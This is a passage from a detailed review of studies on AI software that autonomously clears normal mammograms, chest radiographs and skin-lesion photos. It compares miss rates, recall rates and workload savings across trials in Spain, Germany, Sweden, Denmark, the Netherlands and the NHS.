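| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total reads | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |
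| Healthy women recalled | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI labelled 19,917 examinations normal, which cut reads by 63.6%. The trial's protocol allowed the AI strategy to be up to 5% worse than double reading, in relative terms, on detection and on recall. The strategy met this criterion for detection, where it was clearly better, but not for recall. It found 30 more cancers than double reading and recalled about 220 more women.

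Detecting some of those 30 extra cancers is more valuable than detecting others. The AI strategy found about 16 more invasive cancers (a 10.1% increase) and about 14 more cancers in situ (a 35% increase). Cancers in situ have not spread beyond where they began. Some would never have harmed the woman, and nobody can yet tell which.

### What clearance cost and what AI support added

The 15.2% gain in detection is a poor measure of clearance by the AI, because clearing an examination can't find a cancer. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, 24 of them only in standard reading and 54 only in the AI strategy. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in examinations the AI had cleared, and 13 were in examinations that radiologists read with AI support and judged normal.

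AI clearance missed 11 cancers that the standard strategy detected. Among the remaining examinations, the AI strategy gained 54 cancers and lost 13 relative to the standard strategy, a net gain of 41. If radiologists had read those examinations exactly as they did in the standard strategy, the AI strategy would have detected 187 cancers instead of the standard strategy's 198, a fall of 5.6%, which is slightly more than the margin the trial allowed.

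Any two rounds of double reading would differ on some cancers, so both the 54 and the 13 include ordinary variation between readers. The net gain of 41 is more informative, but it combines the effect of the AI's marks with the effect of reading a list that the AI has already sorted. The trial had no group in which radiologists used AI support on every examination. Such a group might have found up to 11 more cancers than the AI strategy, or fewer if radiologists had dismissed some of them because of the AI's low scores.

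The results differ greatly between the two types of image. AuntMinnie reports that with ordinary mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points, while both stayed stable with tomosynthesis. Combining these figures with the share of examinations cleared gives this breakdown, in which several entries are approximate:

| | Ordinary mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
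| Examinations | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Cleared by the AI | 10,760 (62.1%) | 9,150 (65.5%) |
| Cleared cancers that double reading found | 2 | 9 |
| The same, per 1,000 cleared examinations | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Net gain among the other examinations | 30 | 11 |
| Overall change in cancers found | +28 | +2 |

With tomosynthesis, AI support found barely enough extra cancers to offset those lost through clearance. Clearance saved about 2,000 reads for every cancer lost, against nearly 11,000 with ordinary mammography. At this threshold, clearing tomosynthesis exams would therefore roughly break even for a programme that weighs a missed cancer as 2,000 reads, before counting the false recalls avoided. The number of cancers is small, but a nine-to-two split would be unusual if the AI were equally safe with both types of imaging. One likely reason is that tomosynthesis lets radiologists find fainter cancers,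 which leaves more for the AI to miss. A stricter threshold for tomosynthesis would be an obvious response.

Most of the 11 cleared cancers were subtle. According to ScreenPoint Medical, 10 of them (91%) had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. A single reader would on average have caught about six of the 11. The company also compares the 11 with the 54 cancers that double reading missed. This is the wrong comparison because the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that double reading found, and because the 54 were found through AI-supported reading, which a programme could adopt without letting AI clear any cases.

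For both types of image together, the miss rate among cleared cases was 0.55 per 1,000, with an upper 95% bound of about 0.9. This rate includes only cancers that double reading found, and OncoDaily notes that the paired design could not assess interval cancers. If standard reading finds a cancer that the AI cleared, doctors treat it, so nobody learns whether it would have caused symptoms before the next screen. Follow-up could show how many women the AI cleared later developed cancer, but not how many more would have done so without standard reading.

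ScreenTrustCAD also applied several strategies to the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI as the only reader found 0.98 times as many cancers in this study as two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). This strategy clears every examination the AI does not flag, so it relies on the AI much more than the division used in Córdoba. But the ratio is again a net figure, in which cancers that only the AI flagged can offset cancers that it cleared.

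In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba ask for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before radiologists in any programme stop reading the examinations the AI rates as likely normal. A radiologist can request another mammogram if the first is blurred or badly positioned, but no radiologist would see the ones the AI clears. In March 2026, neither Transpara's European certificate nor its American clearance covered autonomous use.

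### Normal tags and the safety net in Germany

PRAIM was much larger than AITIC and closer to everyday practice, but its design was weaker. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Vara's software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, prepared a safety-net alert for the most suspicious 1.5%, and gave no result for the rest. Radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged normal.

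The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with AI support. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. This seriously biased the assignment to groups, because radiologists could already see the normal tags in the worklist. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because that software let them enlarge all four images at once. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

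The researchers had to change their analysis plan, and weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched on reader and on the proportion tagged normal. After weighting, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, which is 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Weighting also reversed the direction of the recall result. The recall rate was higher in the AI group before weighting (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000) and lower after it (37.4 versus 38.3). The researchers ran many checks on their method and found no sign of remaining bias, but randomisation would have made most of those checks unnecessary.

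Most of the extra detection probably came from the safety net. It showed radiologists 2,233 alerts on examinations they had just called normal. They accepted 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 24% of alerts therefore ended in a recall, compared with 4.6% of the AI-only flags in ScreenTrustCAD. German radiologists were far more willing to change their minds than the Swedish results suggested, perhaps because the alert reached them while they still had the images open. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with an estimated total gain of 1.0 per 1,000. As in Córdoba, many of the additional cancers were in situ (0.6 per 1,000), and the increase in invasive cancers was too small to rule out chance.

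PRAIM then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations with a normal tag. The table compares each version of the AI group with ordinary double reading in the control group.

| | As radiologists actually read | If the AI had cleared all tagged examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detection rate | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Recall rate | −2.5% | −15.0% |
| Consensus meetings | +1.4% | −19.4% |

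The second column still includes the safety net, which the control group never had. Clearance accounts for the difference between the first and second columns, a fall of less than 1% in detection and about 13% in recalls. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women with a normal tag, and only 20 of them had cancer.

The control group gives a less favourable estimate. The AI had also scored these examinations, and most of their readers worked without its support, though some had seen the tag in the worklist. The readers found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI classified as normal. Clearing these examinations would have missed 2.1% of the control group's cancers and avoided 15% of its recalls. These figures are a better guide for a programme that wants to clear examinations without a safety net.

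Per 1,000 examinations tagged normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. This difference could be due to readers being less alert when they see a normal tag, to the way radiologists picked their cases, or to chance. Readers in the AI group recalled slightly more of the tagged women (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8), which is evidence against reduced alertness. If tags do make readers less alert, a human read of a tagged examination is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

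PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to complete the records of cancers found at screening but far too short to count interval cancers.

### Reads and minutes

The savings in AITIC are counts of reads, but PRAIM also measured time. Its radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination with a normal tag and 67 seconds on each of the others. The tagged examinations made up 56.7% of the total, so clearing them would remove that share of the reads but only about 43% of the reading time.

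The tag itself may have sped up reading, especially since the viewer let radiologists read all the tagged examinations one after another. PRAIM could not measure reading times in the control group, so nobody knows how long the same examinations take without a tag. If they take longer than 39 seconds, clearance would save more than 43% of reading time compared with ordinary double reading. The saving would reach 56.7% only if normal examinations took as long as all the others. The true figure is presumably in between, and a programme that already uses tags would already have part of that saving.

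MASAI's saving is also measured in reads. medwireNews quotes the MASAI researchers as saying that they did not measure time. They assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, one radiologist would have needed 4.6 fewer months to read the examinations of the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

Reading is also only part of radiologists' screening work. Hovda and colleagues estimated that Norwegian breast radiologists spend 6.5 person-years on reading, 2.9 on consensus meetings and 6.2 on examining recalled women. Reading thus makes up 42% of their screening work, and screening makes up 22% of their total work.

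Applying PRAIM's percentages to these figures suggests that clearance might save Norway's national programme roughly 2.8 to 3.7 person-years of reading, 0.6 of consensus meetings and 0.9 of recall assessments. The total, 4.3 to 5.2 person-years, is 6% or 7% of the radiologists' work at the breast centres. If recalls rose by 14.8%, as in AITIC, and consensus work stayed the same, the saving would shrink to between 1.9 and 2.8 person-years. Hovda and colleagues add that local testing, computer integration and quality control take time from staff who are already scarce.

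By the same arithmetic, the AI strategy in AITIC, in Córdoba, may have increased radiologists' total work for ordinary mammography, even though it removed 62% of reads. In the earlier simulation there, a read took about 25 seconds for ordinary mammography and 64 for tomosynthesis. At those speeds, clearance in AITIC saved around 150 hours of reading ordinary mammograms and 325 hours of reading tomosynthesis. But the AI strategy recalled about 225 more women after ordinary mammography, and their assessments would take 225 hours at the Norwegian estimate of an hour each. Those assessments also led to 28 more cancer diagnoses. Clearance on its own would have reduced both recalls and reading.

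Tomosynthesis offers the larger saving in time, and it is also where the AI cleared more cancers.

### MASAI, the randomised comparison

MASAI could compare interval cancers between two reading strategies because each woman went through only one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The readers saw the score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could call up the AI's marks after a first look. They were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each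 session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read.

Over two years of follow-up, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000), according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59).

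The trial did not establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers described in news reports. HealthDay (2026) gives the ratio of the two groups' rates as 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI strategy could have led to anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, and the result narrowly met that condition. The evidence for better detection is firmer. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Lund University puts the reduction in reads at 44%.

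None of this tests autonomous clearance, because at least one radiologist read every examination. Both the AI and a human failed to act on any interval cancer in the AI group. MASAI therefore supports removing the second reader from most examinations when the first has AI support, but it can't show what would happen without the first reader. Jessie Gommers, who led the analysis, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

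In MASAI, radiologists reading alone found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or one for every 5,000, according to medwireNews. AITIC used the same version of Transpara, so the AI would have cleared these examinations in Córdoba. The detection rate comes from the first 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group and is based on about six cancers. Two readers who had not seen the low scores might have found more.

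| | Cancers radiologists found per 1,000 low-scoring examinations | Who read them |
|---|---|---|
| AITIC, ordinary mammography | 0.19 | Two radiologists without AI |
| PRAIM, control group | 0.23 | Two radiologists, without the AI viewer |
| MASAI | 0.2 | One radiologist who saw the score |

The results agree remarkably well across three countries and two AI systems. They suggest that when AI clears between half and two-thirds of ordinary mammograms, roughly one cleared woman in 5,000 has a cancer that radiologists would have found. In a double-reading programme, this saves about 10,000 reads for each cancer missed. That trade-off is favourable by the weights used earlier, but the miss rate of roughly 0.2 per 1,000 exceeds a limit of 0.1 per 1,000, and the tomosynthesis result in AITIC is about five times worse.

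A randomised trial that left these examinations unread would have to be very large to detect the harm through interval cancers. If the AI cleared 60% of women and every lost cancer became an interval cancer, the rate would rise from 1.76 to 1.88 per 1,000. A trial would need about 2 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The largest trial now under way is much smaller. Redacción Médica's *La IA afronta su mayor prueba mundial para detectar cáncer de mama* (2026) reports that the NHS began recruiting for a study of AI in routine mammography in November 2026, with a target of 700,000 women over three years. Trials of a realistic size can rule out a large increase in interval cancers, but directly counting the cleared cancers in a paired study like AITIC is a far more sensitive way to measure how many are lost.

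MASAI should provide more such counts. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is running the same AI on the control group's examinations, which no AI analysed during the trial. That will show how many cancers two unaided radiologists found among the women with low scores. The team could also count the interval cancers in these women, because the control group has two years of follow-up too.

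## Chest radiographs: report comparisons and silent trials

An AI that clears chest radiographs has to rule out dozens of findings in the lungs, heart, bones and soft tissues, whereas a breast screening AI looks for one disease, which a biopsy can confirm or rule out. No single test can confirm that all the chest findings are absent. Computed tomography (CT) shows much more than a radiograph, but doctors order it for only some patients. Most studies therefore compare the AI with radiologists' opinions, taken from either the report written at the time or a fresh reading by experts.

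### What counts as normal

Many chest radiographs show something old or harmless, such as a healed rib fracture or a calcified aorta. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that "normal" has no standard definition. It may mean something different for a healthy young patient than for an elderly one with chronic lung disease, and after an operation the reader has to distinguish expected changes from complications.

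The definition can change a miss rate by a factor of 15, judging by the results in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). Three chest radiologists graded 1,670 radiographs from two Dutch hospitals on a five-level scale from normal to critical. The AI gave each radiograph ten scores, one for each abnormality it could detect, and called the radiograph normal if the highest score was below a threshold. At a cautious threshold, it called 314 radiographs normal.

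| What counts as a miss | Misses among the 314 cleared | Miss rate among cleared cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding, including medical devices and calcified aortas | 60 | 19% |
| Clinically relevant findings, such as an enlarged heart, or worse | 15 | 4.8% |
| Urgent or critical findings | 4 | 1.3% |

Even the last row is uncertain, because CT confirmed only one of the four urgent findings, a mass at the root of the lung. Another was a small nodule that CT showed to be a harmless lymph node. The other two were a small patch of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) without CT confirmation and possible scarring from old tuberculosis. An AI built to detect a fixed list of abnormalities can clear a patient whose disease is not on the list. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that the AI missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest.

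### Two Danish comparisons with radiology reports

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI on radiographs of 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Thoracic radiologists found 429 of the radiographs completely normal. The AI cleared 120 of these, or 7.8% of all the radiographs, and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, the clearance rate was higher among outpatients, at 11.6%.

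Only one of the 10 misses was critical. A 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness had a faint pneumonia that became clear on a CT scan five hours later. The original radiology report had also called his radiograph normal.

The AI had a sensitivity of 99.1% for any abnormality and 99.8% for critical ones, compared with 72.3% and 93.5% for the original reports. This comparison makes radiologists look worse than they are. The AI called 309 of the 429 normal radiographs abnormal, which is acceptable for sorting cases but would make a radiologist's reports almost useless. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* notes that the reports had significantly higher specificity. Radiologists also leave harmless findings out of their reports on purpose, and the study counted those omissions as misses.

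The group's second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), counted radiographs with only harmless findings as "unremarkable", as well as completely normal ones. This probably explains much of the rise in the reports' sensitivity, from 72.3% to 87.2%. The study also used a different AI. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* identifies it as Annalise.ai's Enterprise CXR, which the vendor adapted to give one overall probability.

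The study covered 1,961 patients, 730 with unremarkable radiographs and 1,231 with remarkable ones. One thoracic radiologist graded the misses without knowing whether they came from the AI or the report. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor, checked the patient's file or explicitly requested follow-up imaging. The ranges in the table are limits calculated from the published results.

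| | Unremarkable radiographs correctly cleared | Remarkable radiographs missed | Critical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at 99.9% sensitivity | 179 (24.5%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1 |
| AI at 99.0% sensitivity | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 (1.0%) | 1–12 |
| AI at 98.0% sensitivity | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 (2.0%) | 3–14 |
| AI at the reports' sensitivity, 87.2% | – | 158 (12.8%) | 27 |
| Radiology reports | – | 158 (12.8%) | 14 |

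When the AI and the reports missed the same number of radiographs, the AI made nearly twice as many critical misses. It also made 51 clinically significant misses, where the finding called for some action, compared with 44 in the reports. The findings in the remaining misses, 80 by the AI and 100 in the reports, needed no action. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists make less severe errors because they consider the patient's clinical situation. An AI that clears cases therefore has to be more sensitive than the radiologist it replaces. At sensitivities of 95.4% and above, the tested AI made no more critical misses than the reports did.

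Nearly two-thirds of these patients had remarkable radiographs, so a small loss of sensitivity puts many of them among the cleared cases. The miss rate among cleared cases is 1 in 180, or 0.6%, at 99.9% sensitivity and about 6% at 98.0%.

Some of these misses would do no additional harm, because the radiologist had made the same mistake. The critical miss at 99.9% was a barely visible rib fracture that the radiologist had also overlooked. Two more critical misses occurred at 98.0%. One was a possibly misplaced catheter, which the radiologist had also failed to flag. The other was a lesion on the lining of the lung that could have been a tumour or a pleural plaque (a patch of thickening). The radiologist had sent this patient for CT, but autonomous clearance at that threshold would have missed the lesion.

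The researchers read all these thresholds off the same 1,961 cases, so they may not give the same sensitivities elsewhere.

### A year of silent operation at five NHS sites

A silent trial runs the AI on live cases without letting its output affect care. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of the Annalise software this way for 12 months. It processed 63,083 adult radiographs and classified 12,422 (about 20%) as normal.

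For the comparison with radiology reports, software first used the text of each report to label it normal or abnormal. By these labels, the AI and the radiologist agreed that 18.5% of all radiographs were normal. The AI classified about 750 other radiographs as normal when the report apparently did not, which gives a negative predictive value of 94%.

Experts then reviewed the disagreements and found that the software had mislabelled the report in 412 cases. If all 412 were among the AI's roughly 750 apparent misses, more than half of those misses were labelling errors, and the actual negative predictive value was about 97%. Of the remaining disagreements, 31 were clinically significant misses, most of which involved subtle lesions or lesions that overlapped with other structures.

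### Thirty-one misses out of how many?

Storey and colleagues report a clinically significant miss rate of 0.05% (31 of 63,083 radiographs). That total includes 50,661 radiographs that the AI would have sent to a radiologist. Among the 12,422 that it called normal, the rate is 0.25%.

Both figures are correct. A hospital can estimate its additional misses per year by multiplying its total number of radiographs by 0.05%, but the 0.25% is more relevant to a patient whose radiograph the AI has cleared. The 0.05% is a poor measure of the AI's reliability because it shrinks when the AI clears fewer cases. If an AI had called only 630 of the 63,083 radiographs normal and been seriously wrong about 31 of them, its rate would also have been 0.05%, even though it would have been seriously wrong about one in 20 of the patients it cleared.

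The gap is just as large in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023), which covered six weeks of radiographs requested by general practitioners at two NHS trusts. An AI called red dot, made by Behold.ai, scored each radiograph and classified the lowest-scoring ones as "high confidence normal". An independent radiologist checked each of these, nearly always within 24 hours. The AI made 36 errors in this group, which is 0.77% of all 4,654 radiographs but 3.9% of the 930 it called normal.

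| Study and type of miss | Misses | Share of all radiographs | Share of cleared radiographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storey and colleagues, clinically significant | 31 | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Smith and colleagues, any abnormality | 36 | 0.77% | 3.9% |
| Smith and colleagues, looser definition of normal | 22 | 0.47% | 2.4% |
| Plesner and colleagues (2023), any abnormality | 10 | 0.65% | 7.7% |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, urgent or critical | 4 | 0.24% | 1.3% |

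Smith and colleagues used a strict definition of normal, which explains many of the 36 errors. Ten involved long-standing bone changes, such as old rib fractures. Another nine involved images too poor to be called normal, for instance because the top of a lung was missing. Staff at the trusts said reporting clinicians would not have flagged many of the findings, and a definition closer to those clinicians' practice reduced the errors to 22. The Dutch radiologists, by contrast, had classed old rib fractures as clinically relevant.

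The auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 errors clinically significant. But with 930 cleared cases, the upper 95% bound on the rate of significant misses is about 0.32%, so the result is compatible with the 0.25% in the silent trial. The study's list of significant findings also omits consolidation and acute fractures. Pneumonia was the only critical miss in the first Danish study, and an acute rib fracture was the only miss at the strictest threshold in the second.

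The study has other limits as a record of live use. One radiologist did 84% of the audit. Smith and colleagues adjusted the thresholds afterwards so that the AI would clear 20% of cases at each trust, although the live service had cleared different shares. All five authors work for Behold.ai or have a financial stake in it.

Estimates of the work saved have a similar problem. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies and reports that AI sorted 15% to 99.8% of radiographs autonomously, with an average of 42.3%. It lists 28% for the first Danish study and 53% for the Dutch one, but these are shares of the normal radiographs. Of all the radiographs, the AI correctly cleared 7.8% in the Danish study and cleared 18.8% in the Dutch one. The Dutch figure falls to 15.1% if one includes the bedside, children's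 and incomplete radiographs that the study excluded, which humans would still have to read. The average therefore mixes shares of normal radiographs with shares of all radiographs, and is a poor guide to how much work a hospital would save.

### Radiology reports as the reference standard

Reports are a convenient reference because a hospital already has one for nearly every radiograph. Researchers need software to sort tens of thousands of cases into normal and abnormal, and vague wording makes this difficult. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* compared AI findings with the reports on 25,104 radiographs and found 5,289 disagreements. In a sample of these reports, 17.8% contained vague phrases such as "known extensive disease". A radiologist who writes this may have seen everything the AI found without listing it.

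Reviewing only disagreements between the AI and the labelling software leaves some labelling errors undetected. If the software labels a normal report as abnormal and the AI has cleared the radiograph, the two disagree and an expert looks at the case. The review by Storey and colleagues corrected 412 such errors. It would not have revealed cases where the software labelled an abnormal report as normal and the AI also missed the abnormality, because the two agreed.

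The same gap affects radiographs that the AI and the radiologist both misread. In a Finnish primary care study, *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022), the AI correctly cleared 1,692 of 9,579 radiographs and had nine confirmed misses, about 0.5% of the cleared cases, none of them critical. Schalekamp and colleagues object that experts re-read only the radiographs on which the AI and the report disagreed, which biases the result. This does bias an estimate of how often a cleared patient has disease. But disagreements are the right cases for measuring what a hospital loses by removing the radiologist, because the radiologist also missed any disease in the other cleared cases.

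The double-reading study found 47 clinically relevant findings that radiologists had left out of their reports, or 0.19% of radiographs. This is close to the 0.25% of cleared cases in the silent trial, but the comparison is rough because the radiologists had to report difficult cases as well as easy ones, and the 47 include only what a second AI-assisted check picked up.

Following patients would show some of the disease that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Researchers could match the 12,422 cleared radiographs to a cancer registry and count the lung cancers diagnosed in the next year or two, as breast screening programmes count interval cancers. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports that AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest radiographs identified 209 previously undiagnosed lung malignancies,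 so there would be cancers to count. A registry would not help with pneumonia or a small collapsed lung, which may heal or be found at another hospital. Smith and colleagues did not follow patients either, and the radiologists in their audit looked only at radiographs that the AI had called normal. Knowing this could have made them less alert.

### What a silent trial adds and leaves untested

The second Danish dataset came from 12 days in January, and the Dutch one from two weeks in October. A full year at five sites includes every season of chest infections and more of the variation in patients and equipment found in a live service. It also produces enough cleared cases to estimate a low miss rate. With 31 significant misses, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among cleared cases is about 0.17% to 0.35%. Because radiologists do not see the AI's output in a silent trial, it can't influence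 the reports used for comparison.

A silent trial can't show how radiologists would read the remaining cases. In this trial, removing the radiographs the AI cleared would change their worklist fairly little. The share with abnormal reports would rise from about 47% to 57%, and radiologists would still see roughly two-thirds of the normal radiographs. The time saved is also unknown, but Schalekamp and colleagues expect the share of time saved to be smaller than the share of radiographs cleared, as PRAIM's reading times suggest for mammograms.

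Nor does a silent trial show what doctors would do with an AI's "normal". Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need CT even if the radiograph is normal. A radiologist who has read the request can recommend the scan, but an AI that sees only the image cannot. British radiation rules still require a human to sign each report, so a live test without one would need a change in the law. (ChestLink, an AI with European certification for autonomous reports, comes up under "Other programmes and products that clear cases without a human reader".)

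An expected benefit can also fail to appear in live use. In LungIMPACT, an NHS trial with 93,326 chest radiographs, AI moved suspicious cases to the front of the reporting queue in one group. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to CT was 53 days with or without the AI. The median time to lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clearing normal radiographs might likewise shorten the reporting queue without speeding up cancer diagnosis.

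## Discharge of benign skin lesions by AI in the NHS

British radiation rules do not cover photographs of skin. In England, an AI system called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) can already discharge patients whose skin lesions it labels as benign, without a doctor looking at the images. DERM is made by the London company Skin Analytics.

Dermatology services in the United Kingdom receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, according to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those patients have it. As in breast screening, most of the work is ruling cancer out. But cancer is about ten times as common among these patients as among screened women, so an equally accurate AI would miss roughly ten times as many cancers per thousand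 cases it cleared.

### From referral to discharge

A patient urgently referred by a general practitioner (GP) should get a diagnosis or have cancer ruled out within 28 days. In a service with DERM, the patient first sees a photographer or healthcare assistant, who records the patient's history and checks that DERM can assess the lesion. The photographer or assistant photographs the lesion using a smartphone fitted with a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that shows structures just below the skin's surface.

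DERM gives each lesion one of seven labels. Three are cancers: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma. Three are conditions that may need treatment or watching: intraepidermal carcinoma, actinic keratosis and atypical naevus (an unusual mole). The seventh is "benign". DERM assigns the most serious label whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if another diagnosis is more likely. For example, a lesion that is probably a harmless age-related growth is still labelled "melanoma" if it crosses the melanoma threshold.

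A patient leaves the urgent pathway only if DERM labels all her lesions benign. Otherwise, an NHS dermatologist reviews the images and decides the next step. This is normal triage, except that each serious diagnosis has its own threshold instead of there being a single threshold for disease.

According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, discharged patients receive their results with written advice from a healthcare professional to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it continues to change or causes concern.

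DERM does not assess children or patients with more than three suspicious lesions. It can't assess lesions that are ulcerated, already biopsied, too large for the lens, or hidden by hair, tattoos or scars. Lesions under the nails or on the palms, soles, genitals and mucous membranes also go straight to a dermatologist. In the company's NHS data, about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible for DERM.

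### Results in Birmingham and West Suffolk

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) reports on DERM at two hospital trusts between July 2021 and October 2022. The services saw 14,500 cases, and the accuracy analysis covers 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes. Skin Analytics funded the study and employed three of its six authors, and some of the others were its paid advisers or shareholders.

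The company replaced version A of the software with version B in April 2022.

| Hospital and version | Cancers that got a cancer label | Benign lesions labelled benign | Cancers and other lesions needing referral that DERM referred | Assessed patients eligible for discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, A | 96.0% | 49.4% | 93.4% | 26.8% |
| West Suffolk, A | 99.3% | 40.7% | 94.9% | 17.8% |
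| Birmingham, B | 98.9% | 73.4% | 87.4% | 41.2% |
| West Suffolk, B | 100.0% | 70.1% | 89.5% | 25.4% |

Thomas and colleagues report that 15.0% to 31.0% of cases were eligible for discharge. These shares are lower than those in the last column because many cases never reached DERM.

Version B cleared many more harmless lesions than version A and still referred all 248 confirmed cancers, including two that it labelled as intraepidermal carcinoma, a label that also leads to referral. But in Birmingham, version B labelled 97 of the 770 lesions that needed referral as benign, almost twice the share that version A did. None of the 97 was a confirmed cancer, so they must have been precancerous lesions and unusual moles, some of which can become cancer later.

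The method of confirming outcomes favours DERM. A pathologist had to confirm every cancer by examining tissue, but a dermatologist's opinion was enough to confirm that a lesion was benign. For most patients whom DERM would have discharged, that opinion came from a dermatologist who looked at the same smartphone images and knew DERM's conclusion. If both missed a cancer, it counted as a correct clearance. Biopsying everyone would be unethical, as Thomas and colleagues point out, so the only remedy is to follow patients.

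### What the second read found

Both trusts kept a second read, in which a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed every planned discharge within 48 hours. The reviewers sent 39% of these patients on to the hospital. Hospital dermatologists then discharged more than a third of those referred patients based on the images.

Two other evaluations counted the cancers that a second read caught. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, commissioned by the Department of Health and Social Care, covered four sites. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covered the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital in North West England, starting in November 2024.

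| Deployment | Planned AI discharges | Sent on by the second reader | Cancers among these | Cancers per 1,000 planned discharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, version A | 1,561 | 583 | 12 | 7.7 |
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, version B | 1,783 | 734 | 0 | 0 |
| NIHR ARC KSS, four sites | about 2,100 | 754 | 7 | 3.3 |
| North West England | 311 | 80 | 4 | 12.9 |

Thomas and colleagues considered version B's result of zero in 1,783 sufficient evidence for removing the second read. But that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7 per 1,000, and the more recent hospital study found four cancers among far fewer patients. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that removing human review may be premature.

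In total, the second readers reviewed about 5,750 planned discharges and caught 23 cancers, or one for every 250 reads. In the breast screening studies, radiologists did about 10,000 reads for each cancer the AI would have cleared. NICE lists the company's price for a second read as £17, so finding each additional skin cancer cost about £4,250 in second reads. It also took around 94 hospital reviews.

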